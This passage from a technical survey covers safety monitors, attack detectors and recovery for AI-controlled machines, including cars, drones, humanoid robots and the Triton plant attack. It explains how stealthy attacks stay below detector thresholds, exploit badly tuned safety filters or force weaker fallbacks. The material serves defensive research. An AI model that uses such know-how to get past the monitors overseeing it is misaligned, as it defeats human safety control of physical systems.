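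Even where the danger is easy to measure, engineers may be unable to prove that a backup controller always works. Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and co-authors (2021), removes the need for that proof. In each cycle, the backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow the AI's next one. The decision module checks this plan with a model of the machine. If the plan is safe, the machine carries out the AI's command and stores the plan. If not, the module rejects the command, and the machine follows the plan it stored in the previous cycle. A car, for example, would always have a braking plan that it had already checked.

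Neither controller has to be trustworthy, because a bad plan fails the check and the previous plan is still available. But the check has to finish in every cycle, and it is only as reliable as the model and sensor data it uses. The method requires proving the decision module correct instead of the backup controller, which makes sense when a plan is much easier to check than to find.

Physical damage, such as a weakened motor, can shrink the recoverable region even when the software has no fault. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine deviates from its model, and a backup controller that tolerates certain physical failures. This helps with the kinds of faults it was designed for, but the backup may still be unable to handle an unexpected one.

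### Safety filters and their gaps

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A safety filter makes a smaller change by replacing the AI's command with the closest one that satisfies a safety rule. In mathematical terms, it chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_AI‖²

while obeying the rule. A simple rule might say that a robot's hand may approach an obstacle no faster than λ times the distance d between them. If λ is 2 per second, the hand may move at 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. If the AI asks for 0.6 m/s at 0.1 m, the filter reduces the command to 0.2 m/s. If it asks for 0.1 m/s, the filter changes nothing.

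The rule protects the obstacle only if the robot can follow it. At 1 m/s, the hand in this example has to brake at 2 m/s², which is easy for most arms. If λ were 20, the rule would allow 10 m/s at the same distance and then require braking at 200 m/s². The formula would still be correct, but the motors couldn't brake that hard.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Not an Accident* that attackers can exploit badly fitting settings in the safety filters of humanoid robots. They tested seven common filters and caused failures in all of them, both in simulation and on a real Unitree G1. The attacks required no more than an ordinary user's access to the robot, but they did require detailed knowledge of its filter, task and surroundings. The right settings depend on the task and on where the obstacles are, and no known method finds them for every case. The filters also check only the current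 step, so they can correct one movement and still let the robot reach a position with no safe way out.

The pendulum's monitor has the same weakness, but it is harder to fix in a humanoid. The pendulum's state has four numbers, and engineers can estimate its recoverable region in advance. A humanoid's state includes the position and often the speed of every joint, and its recoverable region changes whenever someone moves an object near it, such as a chair.

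The study doesn't show how often such failures could occur in practice. Bao and colleagues write that many situations permit no successful attack, and that they can't yet estimate how many permit one. On the real robot, they tried one situation per filter, using only the upper body and stationary obstacles. They also left out the robot's perception software, whose errors might make an attack harder or easier.

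Bao and colleagues suggest that a robot could refuse changes to tasks already on its schedule, which would make it less flexible but remove much of an attacker's influence. Filters could also adjust their settings as the surroundings change. A more complete solution would be a filter that plans ahead and accepts a movement only if a safe continuation exists, much as Black-Box Simplex does. They consider this an open research problem for humanoids. They also discuss a monitor that halts the robot when it collides with something, but by then it may already have hit someone, and a humanoid that stops abruptly can fall over.

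## How fast must an attack be detected and undone?

A safety monitor that relies on a spoofed sensor can leave the AI in charge until recovery is impossible. An anomaly detector can expose the false reading, but it has to do so early. Detection, the switch to a trusted controller and the recovery itself must together take less time than the machine needs to reach an unsafe state:

T_detect + T_switch + T_recover < T_unsafe.

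Suppose a false position reading makes a car drift sideways at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.9 m from the oncoming lane. It would enter that lane in 1.8 s. If detection takes 0.6 s, switching 0.1 s and recovery 0.8 s, the drift ends after 1.5 s, with 0.3 s left over. If detection took 1 s instead, the total would be 1.9 s, and the car would enter the oncoming lane before the drift ended.

### Comparing measurements with a physical model

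A car travelling at 10 m/s should move about 1 m in 0.1 s. If its satellite receiver reports 1.3 m, the measurement differs from the physical model's prediction by 0.3 m. Engineers call this difference the residual, r.

Sensors are noisy, so one large residual proves little. Many detectors therefore add up residuals over time, using the cumulative-sum rule that *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) sets out:

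S = max(0, S + |r| − b).

With each sample, the detector adds the size of the residual to a running total S and subtracts an allowance b for ordinary errors. S can't fall below zero. When S rises above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

With b = 0.1 m and a threshold of 1 m, a steady residual of 0.3 m adds 0.2 m to S per sample. S reaches 1.0 m at the fifth sample and 1.2 m at the sixth, which raises the alarm. At ten samples a second, detection takes the 0.6 s allotted in the car's budget. A steady residual of 0.1 m adds nothing, so it never raises the alarm.

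| Allowance b | Threshold | Time to alarm at a residual of 0.3 m | Total with switching and recovery | Largest steady residual that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 s | 1.2 s | 0.1 m |
| 0.1 m | 1 m | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 0.1 m |
| 0.1 m | 2 m | 1.1 s | 2.0 s (too late) | 0.1 m |
| 0.2 m | 1 m | 1.1 s | 2.0 s (too late) | 0.2 m |

A lower threshold detects attacks sooner but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5 m, two consecutive readings that are each off by 0.4 m raise an alarm, while a threshold of 1 m requires four. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to use the machine's dynamics and noise to calculate the threshold that gives a chosen false-alarm rate.

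Delays of this length are realistic. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), detection took an average of 0.35 s for sensor attacks and 0.61 s for actuator attacks. The first suspicious value usually appeared in the control cycle after the attack began. Most of the delay came from waiting for more suspicious cycles, so that a brief fault wouldn't raise the alarm.

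### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the allowance can keep every residual within it. Suppose the car's position estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each new measurement, as in the simple tracker with K = 0.2. A steady residual of 0.1 m then shifts the estimate by 0.02 m per sample, or 0.2 m per second. The controller steers to correct this false shift, so the real car uses up its 0.9 m margin in 4.5 s without triggering an alarm.

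An attacker can also avoid an alarm by using short bursts. Five samples with a residual of 0.3 m bring S to exactly 1.0, just short of an alarm, and ten clean samples bring it back to zero, after which the attacker can start again. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes such on-off attacks on power grids. They are especially effective where operators accept very few false alarms, because that requires a high threshold.

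Even very slow attacks can cause large errors. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates an attack that shifts the satellite-derived positions of a whole drone swarm together, so the distances between the drones still look right. With a shift of 1 cm/s, the error grew to 3.6 m in 400 s. When some drones had an independent position reference, such as a camera, the swarm could correct all its members' positions to within about 0.5 m.

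Hidden attacks can also show up in the pattern of the residuals. Ordinary noise falls on both sides of zero in random order, but an attack that steadily pushes the readings one way disrupts that pattern. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) tests for this randomness on a simulated ground vehicle. One attack in the study passed both randomness tests but set off the cumulative-sum alarm, which is a good reason to use the tests and the alarm together. Testing a longer window of samples reveals more hidden attacks but slows the response.

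Existing drone software is less sensitive than these detectors. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that the checks in the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots look for obvious failures, such as a stalled sensor or a sudden jump. Their developers set them cautiously to avoid false alarms in normal flight, so small delays spread over many control cycles can degrade the flight without any warning.

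Hidden attacks usually push the machine more gently, which leaves more time to detect them, but they can still go undetected for longer than the time available. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), detecting every hidden satellite-navigation attack took up to 15 s on a drone and up to 18.5 s on a rover. The car in the example would have crossed the line after 4.5 s.

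### A deadline that depends on speed and position

The 1.8 s in the car's budget assumes the drift stays at 0.5 m/s. Suppose instead the car is driving straight at 36 km/h when a false reading makes it steer into a curve with a radius of 100 m. Its sideways acceleration is v²/R, or 1 m/s², and it covers the 0.9 m to the line in 1.3 s. At 72 km/h, the same curve gives 4 m/s², and the car crosses the line after 0.67 s, just before the trusted controller takes over at 0.7 s.

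At 36 km/h the car can still recover. When the trusted controller takes over, the car has moved 0.25 m sideways and is drifting at 0.7 m/s. If it steers back equally hard, it stops drifting after another 0.7 s and 0.25 m, so it uses only about 0.5 m of its margin. Yet the three times in the simple budget add up to 1.4 s, which is over the 1.3 s limit. The budget is cautious because it ignores that the car's drift slows during recovery.

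A more exact method calculates the machine's reachable states, all the states it could be in at each future moment. In *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) do this when the alarm goes off, starting from an estimate of the current state and allowing for a known error in the physical model. The recovery deadline is the last control step before the set of reachable states touches the unsafe region. A solver then looks for commands that bring the machine to a safe target by that deadline without passing through an unsafe state.

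In one simulation, a turning vehicle became unsafe when the difference between its wheel speeds exceeded 2.75 m/s. In two tests, the alarm came 1.6 s after the attack began. With delayed sensor data, the difference had reached 2.31 m/s by then, and the deadline was four control steps, or 80 ms. With replayed data, it had reached 2.23 m/s, and the deadline was 100 ms. The calculations took less than 1 ms. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, they took up to 11 ms, more than half of a 20 ms control step.

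The method recovered each of the five simulated systems from three kinds of attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues guarantee that a recovery plan works if the machine applies it immediately, the start of the attack is known fairly accurately and the model's error stays within its limit. They don't guarantee that a plan exists. If the machine is already at the edge of the unsafe region when the alarm goes off, the deadline has passed.

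### Estimating the present from trusted data

The recovery controller needs to know where the machine is, but the current sensor data may be false. One solution is to keep a record of recent state estimates and commands. After an alarm, the computer discards the estimates made since the attack began, takes the last trusted one and works forward. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) gives the step for a simple linear model:

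x_next = Ax + Bu.

Here x is the estimated state and u is the command the computer sent. A and B are tables of numbers that describe, respectively, how the machine moves by itself and how it responds to commands. The computer repeats the step until it reaches the present. If the car was in the middle of its lane at the last trusted moment, and its recorded commands made it drift at 0.5 m/s for six steps of 0.1 s, it is now 0.3 m off centre, regardless of the receiver's reading.

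This estimate gets worse with time. If the model can be wrong by up to 2 cm per step, the error is at most 12 cm after six steps. After 15 s, the time it took to be sure of detecting a hidden attack on the drone, the error could be 3 m, almost the width of a lane. A late alarm therefore leaves less time for recovery and makes its starting point less certain.

The computer must also determine when the attack began. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) warns against using the time of the alarm as the start time, because data recorded between the start of the attack and the alarm may already be false. It calls for better methods of identifying the start time and the affected sensors.

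If only some sensors are under attack, the others can correct the estimate. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) continually updates the probability that each sensor is compromised and disables only the suspicious ones. When these probabilities are inconclusive, the controller can deliberately make a movement that would produce different readings depending on which sensor is compromised. This might identify the compromised sensor sooner, but a car near the edge of its lane has little room to make such a movement safely.

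### A small vehicle pulls over

*Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of recovery on a real robotic vehicle. The vehicle was following a straight line when a false position reading steered it towards the opposite lane. The alarm came 1.5 s later. The recovery controller had to park the vehicle on the road shoulder using only the vehicle's last trusted state, its recorded commands and a physical model.

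Recovery took an average of 30.5 control steps of 100 ms each, or about 3 s, so the whole process lasted about 4.5 s. Each command took 8.33 ms to calculate, a small part of the control step. The vehicle reached the shoulder in 80% of runs. This rose to 100% when the controller could also use the sensors that weren't under attack.

An earlier method calculates a strict deadline first, then looks for a plan that meets it. It never found one on this vehicle. The deadline is calculated from reachable sets, which include every error the model allows for, so it can be much earlier than the real one. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues instead choose the commands most likely to reach the target quickly, which always produces a plan, though the plan may fail.

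They counted a run as successful if the vehicle finished in the target area. That criterion doesn't show whether the vehicle would have hit an oncoming car in the 1.5 s before the alarm. They also assumed a working detector, so the test is little evidence of how soon a real one would react.

False alarms were fairly harmless in simulation. A drone always returned to its proper height after one, and simpler systems reached their targets in 97% of cases. When recovery is this gentle, a designer can lower the threshold to detect attacks faster, though this may not hold on busy roads.

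### Restarting without waiting for an alarm

If an intruder has taken over the computer, its records and attack detector may be unreliable. Restarting the computer periodically removes the need to detect the intruder. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a separate hardware timer that the intruder can't reach. When the timer expires, the computer restarts and loads clean software from read-only memory.

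At first, all outside connections stay closed and a simple safety controller runs the machine. The computer calculates how long an attacker could then be allowed to control the machine before the next restart. The interval must be short enough that, by the end of that restart, even the worst possible commands could not have made the machine unsafe or left it in a state from which the safety controller could not recover it. The computer sets the timer accordingly, opens the connections and starts the normal controller. If no interval is safe, the safety controller keeps running the machine until one is.

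The approach relies on physical inertia, so it suits slow processes best:

| | Laboratory helicopter | Simulated warehouse heating |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time between restarts | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (1 h 44 min) |
| Restart time | 0.39 s | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the normal controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The helicopter is a two-motor test rig that Abdi and colleagues chose because it is very unstable. Its normal controller is unavailable more than a third of the time, and 1.23 s may be too short to set up an internet connection. For such machines, Abdi and colleagues also consider restarting at fixed intervals without the safety calculation. This gives no guarantee, but it helps if attackers usually need longer than one interval to do damage.

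A restart doesn't repair the flaw that let the intruder in. *YOLO* restarts the controller every few seconds and therefore also changes the software each time, so that an attack that worked before may fail. A restart also doesn't help against a spoofed sensor, and the safety calculation assumes that the sensor readings are correct.

Many robots also take far too long to restart. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025) found in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, strayed more than 0.4 m from its path if recovery took longer than 0.2 s. Restarting its control program took 3.56 s, and restarting the whole computer took 87.3 s.

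Their own system, Gecko, restores a clean copy of the program's data and replaces the attacked feature with a simpler one, so the attacker can't use the same flaw again. It also prevents programs from changing sensor settings after start-up, which avoids a slow recalibration. With Gecko, tasks met 83.3% of their deadlines during recovery, and normal running time rose by 8.28%. Unlike periodic restarting, both Gecko and the task-level restart in Banerjee and Hasan's REPOSE need a detector.

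A machine with several controllers can avoid the gap in control. In *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) let the controllers take turns, each reloading its software just before its turn. A detector can end a turn early, but the rotation removes an intruder even if the detector misses the attack. They tested this only in simulation.

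An attacker may also remain active after the alarm. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) considers a manufacturing system in which the attacker can trigger certain forbidden operations. The recovery method moves the system into a set of states where none of those operations is possible and keeps it there. The plant can still run, but with fewer functions.

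### When several controllers share one safety margin

Recovery times that are safe for each part of a system separately can be too long together. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate three connected rooms whose average temperature must stay between 15 and 20°C. An attacker can take over the temperature control in all three rooms, at once or in turn. For each room, the researchers calculate how fast hostile commands use up the safety margin. In its simplest form, their condition is

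ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + ρ₃T₃ ≤ c,

where ρ is that rate, T is the room's recovery time and c is the margin before the attack. The controls in the first two rooms are much more powerful than in the third, so those rooms have to recover faster.

The average temperature stayed in range when the recovery times were 0.0092 s for the first two rooms and 0.1009 s for the third, whether the attacks came together, one after another or partly overlapping. In another run, the times were 0.0116 s for the first two rooms and 0.140 s for the third. The first two recovered, but the third was still under attack when the average fell below 15°C. The whole system failed at that point because the limit applied to the average, not to any single room.

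Real rooms don't cool in milliseconds, so only the relative sizes of these times are meaningful. The simulations are also better evidence than the accompanying guarantee. Badr and Al Maruf refine the condition by letting the rate change as the margin shrinks, and they report a total loss of 4.85 against a margin of 5. But applying their formula to the rates they list gives about 8.3, which would not satisfy the condition.

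### What survives when the model is learned

Replacing the normal controller with a neural network doesn't by itself weaken the restart guarantee, because the calculation already allows for the worst commands any controller could give. A backdoored network would come back with each restart, but the time limit would still contain it, as long as the network can't interfere with the safety controller or the timer.

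Replacing the physical model with a neural network is a bigger change. The recovery deadline depends on a known limit on the model's error, and a network that predicts well on test data may make large errors in unfamiliar situations. If the network's ordinary errors reach 0.2 m, the allowance b has to rise to 0.2 m, and the alarm in the car example then comes too late.

Some guarantees still hold in a weaker form. The monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a learned model to forecast how far a system will be from breaking a safety rule. It subtracts a margin based on its recent errors and predicts safety only if the result is positive. This gives a lower limit on the probability of safety, even in unfamiliar situations, but the limit holds only on average over time. With a 95% limit, 500 of 10,000 predictions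 can be wrong. At ten predictions a second, all 500 could fall within 50 seconds, and an attacker would try to cause such a period.

The evidence for learned recovery controllers comes from tests. *SpecGuard* (2024) trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding it for following the vehicle's mission rules during an attack. On simulated vehicles, it recovered twice as often as five earlier methods, and on real ones it used 13.6 to 15.3% of the processor. These results apply only to the attacks tested and don't guarantee that the vehicle will be safe by a given deadline.

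## When is stopping the machine the wrong response to an attack?

A machine that may not recover from an attack can still stop, and the usual rule in industry is to cut the power when in doubt. This works well for a robot arm in a cage because its brakes lock when the power goes off, nobody is within reach, and the arm stays still without relying on software that an intruder may control. Cutting the power would be dangerous for a car in the fast lane and disastrous for an airliner in flight.

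### What "stop" can mean

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to rest but leaves the power on. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that an emergency stop must generally be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception if keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the standstill is monitored.

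In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the machine keeps moving until it reaches a place where stopping is acceptable, such as the hard shoulder of a motorway. If no such place is nearby, the machine has to be fail-operational, able to keep performing a necessary function after a fault.

| Machine | If it loses all power at once | More suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Caged robot arm | The brakes hold it | Remove power |
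| Car in a fast lane | It slows down among fast traffic | Minimal-risk manoeuvre to the shoulder |
| Airliner | The crew may lose control | Fail-operational flight to a runway |
| Chemical plant | Pumps and cooling may stop too | Shutdown in a planned order |
| Walking humanoid | It falls | Controlled stop with the power on |

These are typical cases, and the details can change the answer. *Physical AI* warns that removing power may release a load, so even the caged arm needs a gripper that keeps its hold without power. In a chemical plant, some reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops, so shutting down safely may mean closing some valves, opening others and keeping the cooling running.

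### A humanoid needs software to stand still

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), a feasibility study by a team at Siemens, describes a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid that moved small cubes along a conveyor in a cell of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a row of light beams, guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency-stop button were wired to a safety-rated controller, which sent the stop command to the robot by radio.

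The team built everything outside the robot from certified components, so that any part of the safety chain they couldn't certify had to be in the robot. They compared the chain with a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, which has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. The last part of the Siemens design, a pair of monitored switches that cut the power, accounts for 1.45 of those failures. In the humanoid's cell, a radio link and the robot's balancing software replace the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for that combination.

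A humanoid robot's safe state is balanced standing, which requires its sensors, motors and control software to keep working. If its computer crashes after a stop, the humanoid falls, whereas a robot arm stays where it is. A humanoid is also harder to stop, because it usually has to put down any raised foot first and can fall if it stops too abruptly.

Ding and colleagues put the longest response at about 1.1 s, including up to 1 s for the robot's own movement. This assumes the normal radio delay of up to 39 ms. The radio link's watchdog timer allows up to 192 ms, which would raise the total to about 1.3 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed the safety standard assumes, covers about 1.8 m in 1.1 s and 2 m in 1.3 s. The light curtain would have to be at least that far from the robot, with more added for the person's reach and the robot's own walking, but the cell's shorter side is only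 1.5 m.

When the researchers cut communication in four different ways, three times each, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. These twelve successes are encouraging but too few to rule out rare failures, since a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still pass all twelve trials 28% of the time. The team left measurements of reliability and stopping distance to a later study and does not claim that the whole system is certified.

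### Can the safety function stay separate from the AI?

Safety engineers normally keep the safety function separate from whatever it guards against. For example, a switch that cuts power to a robot arm works regardless of what the arm's software does, so the designer can treat the AI and its computer as untrusted, including when an intruder is on that computer.

The humanoid's cell has much less of this separation. The stop command goes to a program on the robot's onboard Linux computer, which isn't safety-rated and also runs the balancing software. Laflamme used his UniBLEed attack to take control of the computer that handles movement on the same robot model. An intruder with that control could probably make the robot ignore a stop command or fall. The Siemens tests covered lost messages but didn't cover a compromised receiver.

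A designer could restore part of the separation by giving the balancing software its own isolated computer and motion sensors, and running the task-planning AI elsewhere. This resembles the Simplex architecture, with balancing as the trusted part. It would keep an intruder in the task planner from directly controlling the legs, but someone would still have to show that the balancing software is reliable, which is difficult when that software is a learned model. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the walking speed and treating a balancing failure as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. One such protection that doesn't depend on the robot's computer is keeping people farther away than the robot can fall.

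### When a controlled fall is better

A humanoid that is running or turning hard may be unable to stop without falling. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to stop a G1 humanoid and two others trained to predict whether the stop would succeed. One predictor estimates the probability of success from the outcomes of earlier attempts. The other estimates how close the robot will come to a fall, based on its height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop only if both have given favourable estimates over several recent control steps. Otherwise its motors just resist movement, which softens the fall.

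In simulation, the researchers started the robot in poses and at speeds taken from recorded human movements and ordered an immediate stop. It stopped upright in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the robot could recover only up to around 2 to 3 m/s.

The system is cautious about approving stops. Long and colleagues report that it approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and that 99.78% of approved stops succeeded. If both figures cover the same attempts, the system would have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have fallen unnecessarily. That may be acceptable in an empty test area but not beside a person. The two networks also rely on the robot's motion and joint sensors, so a false tilt reading could trigger a deliberate fall.

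*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes a more preventive approach. Its monitor learns the states from which a fixed stopping program can recover, so that the robot can stay within them. An emergency stop should then work whenever someone presses the button, but the robot must sometimes move more slowly than its task would allow. Ding and colleagues point out that such a monitor gives a probability rather than the kind of guarantee a certifier needs.

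### Forcing a stop or a weaker backup

An attacker can also cause harm by triggering a safety response. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, inserted false obstacles into a simulated car's object detections. On the motorway, the car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of runs. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the gap to another vehicle fell below 1.2 s. If two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as its driver's reaction time, which is often more than 1.2 s.

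In 72.6% of the false stops, the obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 s. Requiring an obstacle to persist before the car brakes cut false braking by 63.7%. But at 120 km/h, the car travels another 10 m towards a real obstacle during a 0.3 s wait. In other runs, the researchers made a real car ahead disappear for more than 0.4 s, and 27.3% of those runs ended in a collision, partly because the controller treated the car as new when it reappeared. A persistence check could delay braking further in that situation. It also does little against an attacker who can keep the false obstacle in view for longer.

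An attacker can force a machine onto its backup as the first step of a larger attack. Suppose a car checks its camera against its lidar, and relies on the camera alone when the lidar fails. An attacker who blinds the lidar then only has to fool the camera, and may be able to do so with a printed pattern that the lidar would have contradicted.

*Physical AI* describes a "fallback ladder", a ranked list of responses favouring those that don't rely on the failed component. If an attack caused the failure, the designer also has to consider which other components the attacker can reach. A camera is a good backup for a lidar with a broken motor, but a poor one if someone at the roadside is attacking both sensors.

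Returning to normal operation involves a similar choice. If the machine resumes by itself when the disturbance ends, an attacker can repeatedly switch it in and out of normal operation. If it waits for a person, as the humanoid cell does, one short disturbance can cause a long stoppage. If one attendant needs ten minutes for each of 20 stopped vehicles, the last vehicle is stopped for 3 hours and 20 minutes.

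### A safety check that opens a way in

An emergency can also give an intruder new access. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2026) combines three kinds of diagram that engineers usually keep apart. An attack graph lists what each step of an intrusion requires and what access it gives. A fault tree shows how small failures combine into larger ones. An event tree lists, in order, the safety steps that follow a fault and their possible outcomes. Earlier models linked attacks to faults but ended with the safety response.

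Safety Graph describes the whole plant by a set of facts that are currently true, such as "the workstation is connected". An attack step, a fault or a safety step can occur only when the facts it requires are true. It then changes the set:

new facts = (old facts − facts it makes false) ∪ facts it makes true.

The sign ∪ combines the two sets, so a safety step can supply a fact that a later attack step needs. A planning program searches for the shortest sequence of steps that leads to a chosen disaster.

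The researchers tested the model on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used as a benchmark. They connected the simulation to working control software, an operator display and a firewall, and modelled 32 faults with about 190 safety steps. In their scenario, the intruder started with access to the office network, and the disaster was a ruptured reactor.

Without the safety steps, the program found a way to cause a pressure fault but no way to rupture the reactor. Two earlier models from the same research group also found none. With the safety steps included, the program found a path:

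1. The intruder gets through to the process controller and causes a pressure fault, and an operator notices the alarm.
2. The prescribed procedure tells the operator to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation that is normally off the network.
3. Connecting the workstation brings it within the intruder's reach, and the intruder uses it to load false pressure settings.
4. Further protections fail, and the reactor ruptures.

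The operator does nothing wrong, and the response can even look like a normal recovery. Skipping the inspection removes this attack path but leaves the controller's program unchecked. Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation during the inspection or adding network controls. When they changed the model accordingly, the path failed at the step where the intruder must find the workstation.

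The researchers replayed the path on the test system, so it isn't purely theoretical, but they didn't test it in a real plant. The model covers only known software flaws and can't be used to estimate how likely the path is. It gives the order of the steps but not how long they take, so it doesn't show whether the operator could intervene in time. Experts must also list the side effects of each safety step. If nobody records that the inspection connects a workstation, the program can't find the path.

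### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which Hart Energy reports had been identified as the Petro Rabigh complex. The Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down if the process became dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites investigators' finding that the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Poor separation between the networks helped them move from one to the other.

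The malware, called Triton, altered the controllers' firmware in working memory. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), this change let an attacker read and modify a controller's memory and run any code on it while the controller kept operating. The change worked regardless of the position of the controller's physical key switch, which normally restricts reprogramming.

The plant shut down because the attack went wrong. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that, according to investigators, the controllers went into their safe state because a check comparing the program code on redundant processors failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The plant's protection worked, but better-written malware might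 not have triggered it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two emergency shutdowns. Jeffries and colleagues write that the safety system's support team didn't at first recognise the failures as an attack, and that the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. A plant that restarts after an unexplained stop may therefore restart with the intruder still in its systems.

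Altering the safety controllers wouldn't have caused an accident while the process stayed within its limits. But if the process had gone wrong, by chance or through a second attack, the controllers might not have stopped it. CISA considers it very likely that someone had developed a second component to attack the process, but none had been found. Dark Reading reports that the safety system monitored burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas. The FBI says the attackers could have caused major damage and deaths.

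The Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian government research institute and alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. No court has tested these allegations. The FBI says the attackers later got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. Attackers can therefore learn from an emergency response what to avoid next time.

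Stopping was the right response here, although the company lost production. Jeffries and colleagues recommend adding protection that is harder to hack, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from electrical relays. A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, even if every computer in the plant shows normal readings.

### Should an emergency stop have to prove who sent it?

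The Triconex controllers accepted programming commands over the network without authentication. Few engineers would object to requiring authentication for these commands, because wrongly refusing a program change only causes a delay. CISA warns that signed programs are only a stopgap, since an attacker with access to the engineering workstation could sign malicious code with the certificates stored there.

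It is harder to decide which emergency stop messages a machine should obey. If it obeys all of them, anyone who can send one can halt a production line or make a car brake on a motorway. If it obeys only authenticated messages, it may refuse a genuine stop because a key has expired or someone has not registered a replacement remote control. The Vision 60 has both problems, since a stranger on its network can trigger its emergency stop and an attacker can lock out the operator who needs to stop it.

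The time authentication takes is a weaker objection than the risk of refusing a genuine stop, which is much worse than delaying it by a few milliseconds. Encryption added at most about 4 ms on average in the factory networks that Beuster and colleagues measured, while the humanoid took up to a second to come to rest.

On a fixed machine, a wired stop button avoids most of the dispute. Pressing the button opens a circuit, and the loss of current makes the switches cut the power. There is no message to authenticate and no key that can expire, and a broken wire also stops the machine. An attacker needs physical access to the button or cable. But a robot that moves around a warehouse can't stay wired to a button, and cutting the power is the wrong response for a humanoid.

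The humanoid cell uses PROFIsafe, a safety protocol that works over radio and relies on sequence numbers, a watchdog and a checksum. Because the checksum is designed to catch accidental errors, an intruder who knows the format can calculate a valid one for a forged message. Protection against forgery also requires a secret key.

Even perfect authentication can't prevent forced stops on a wireless link if the robot stops whenever messages no longer arrive, because an attacker can jam the radio. The message that allows the robot to keep running therefore needs authentication most. Suppose the controller sends a fresh, authenticated "continue" message every 50 ms, and the robot stops if three in a row are missing or invalid. Pressing the stop button ends the messages. An expired key then causes an unnecessary stop but can't block a genuine one, and an intruder without the key can't keep the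 robot moving after someone has pressed the button.

Stopping the machine after three missed messages in a row causes more unnecessary stops than waiting for a fourth. If 1% of messages are lost at random, three in a row will go missing about once every 14 hours, and four in a row about once in two months of continuous operation. But waiting for the fourth delays a genuine stop by another 50 ms, in which a walking person covers 8 cm. Radio losses often come in bursts, so unnecessary stops would probably be more frequent than these figures suggest.

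This design suits machines that can stop safely at any moment. If a sudden stop is dangerous, the response can depend on how certain the signal is. A car that loses its remote link could slow down and pull onto the shoulder, and a humanoid could finish its step before standing still. An attacker can still interrupt the machine's work, but it is harder for them to cause a crash or a fall.

Restarting should always require authentication. Refusing a restart leaves the machine stopped, but accepting a forged one can set it moving while someone is inside its cell. In the Siemens cell, an operator has to clear the area and confirm the restart at a control panel. The intruder in the Safety Graph study started from a network that could reach a panel of this kind.

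## How can hazards, attacks and timing be analysed together?

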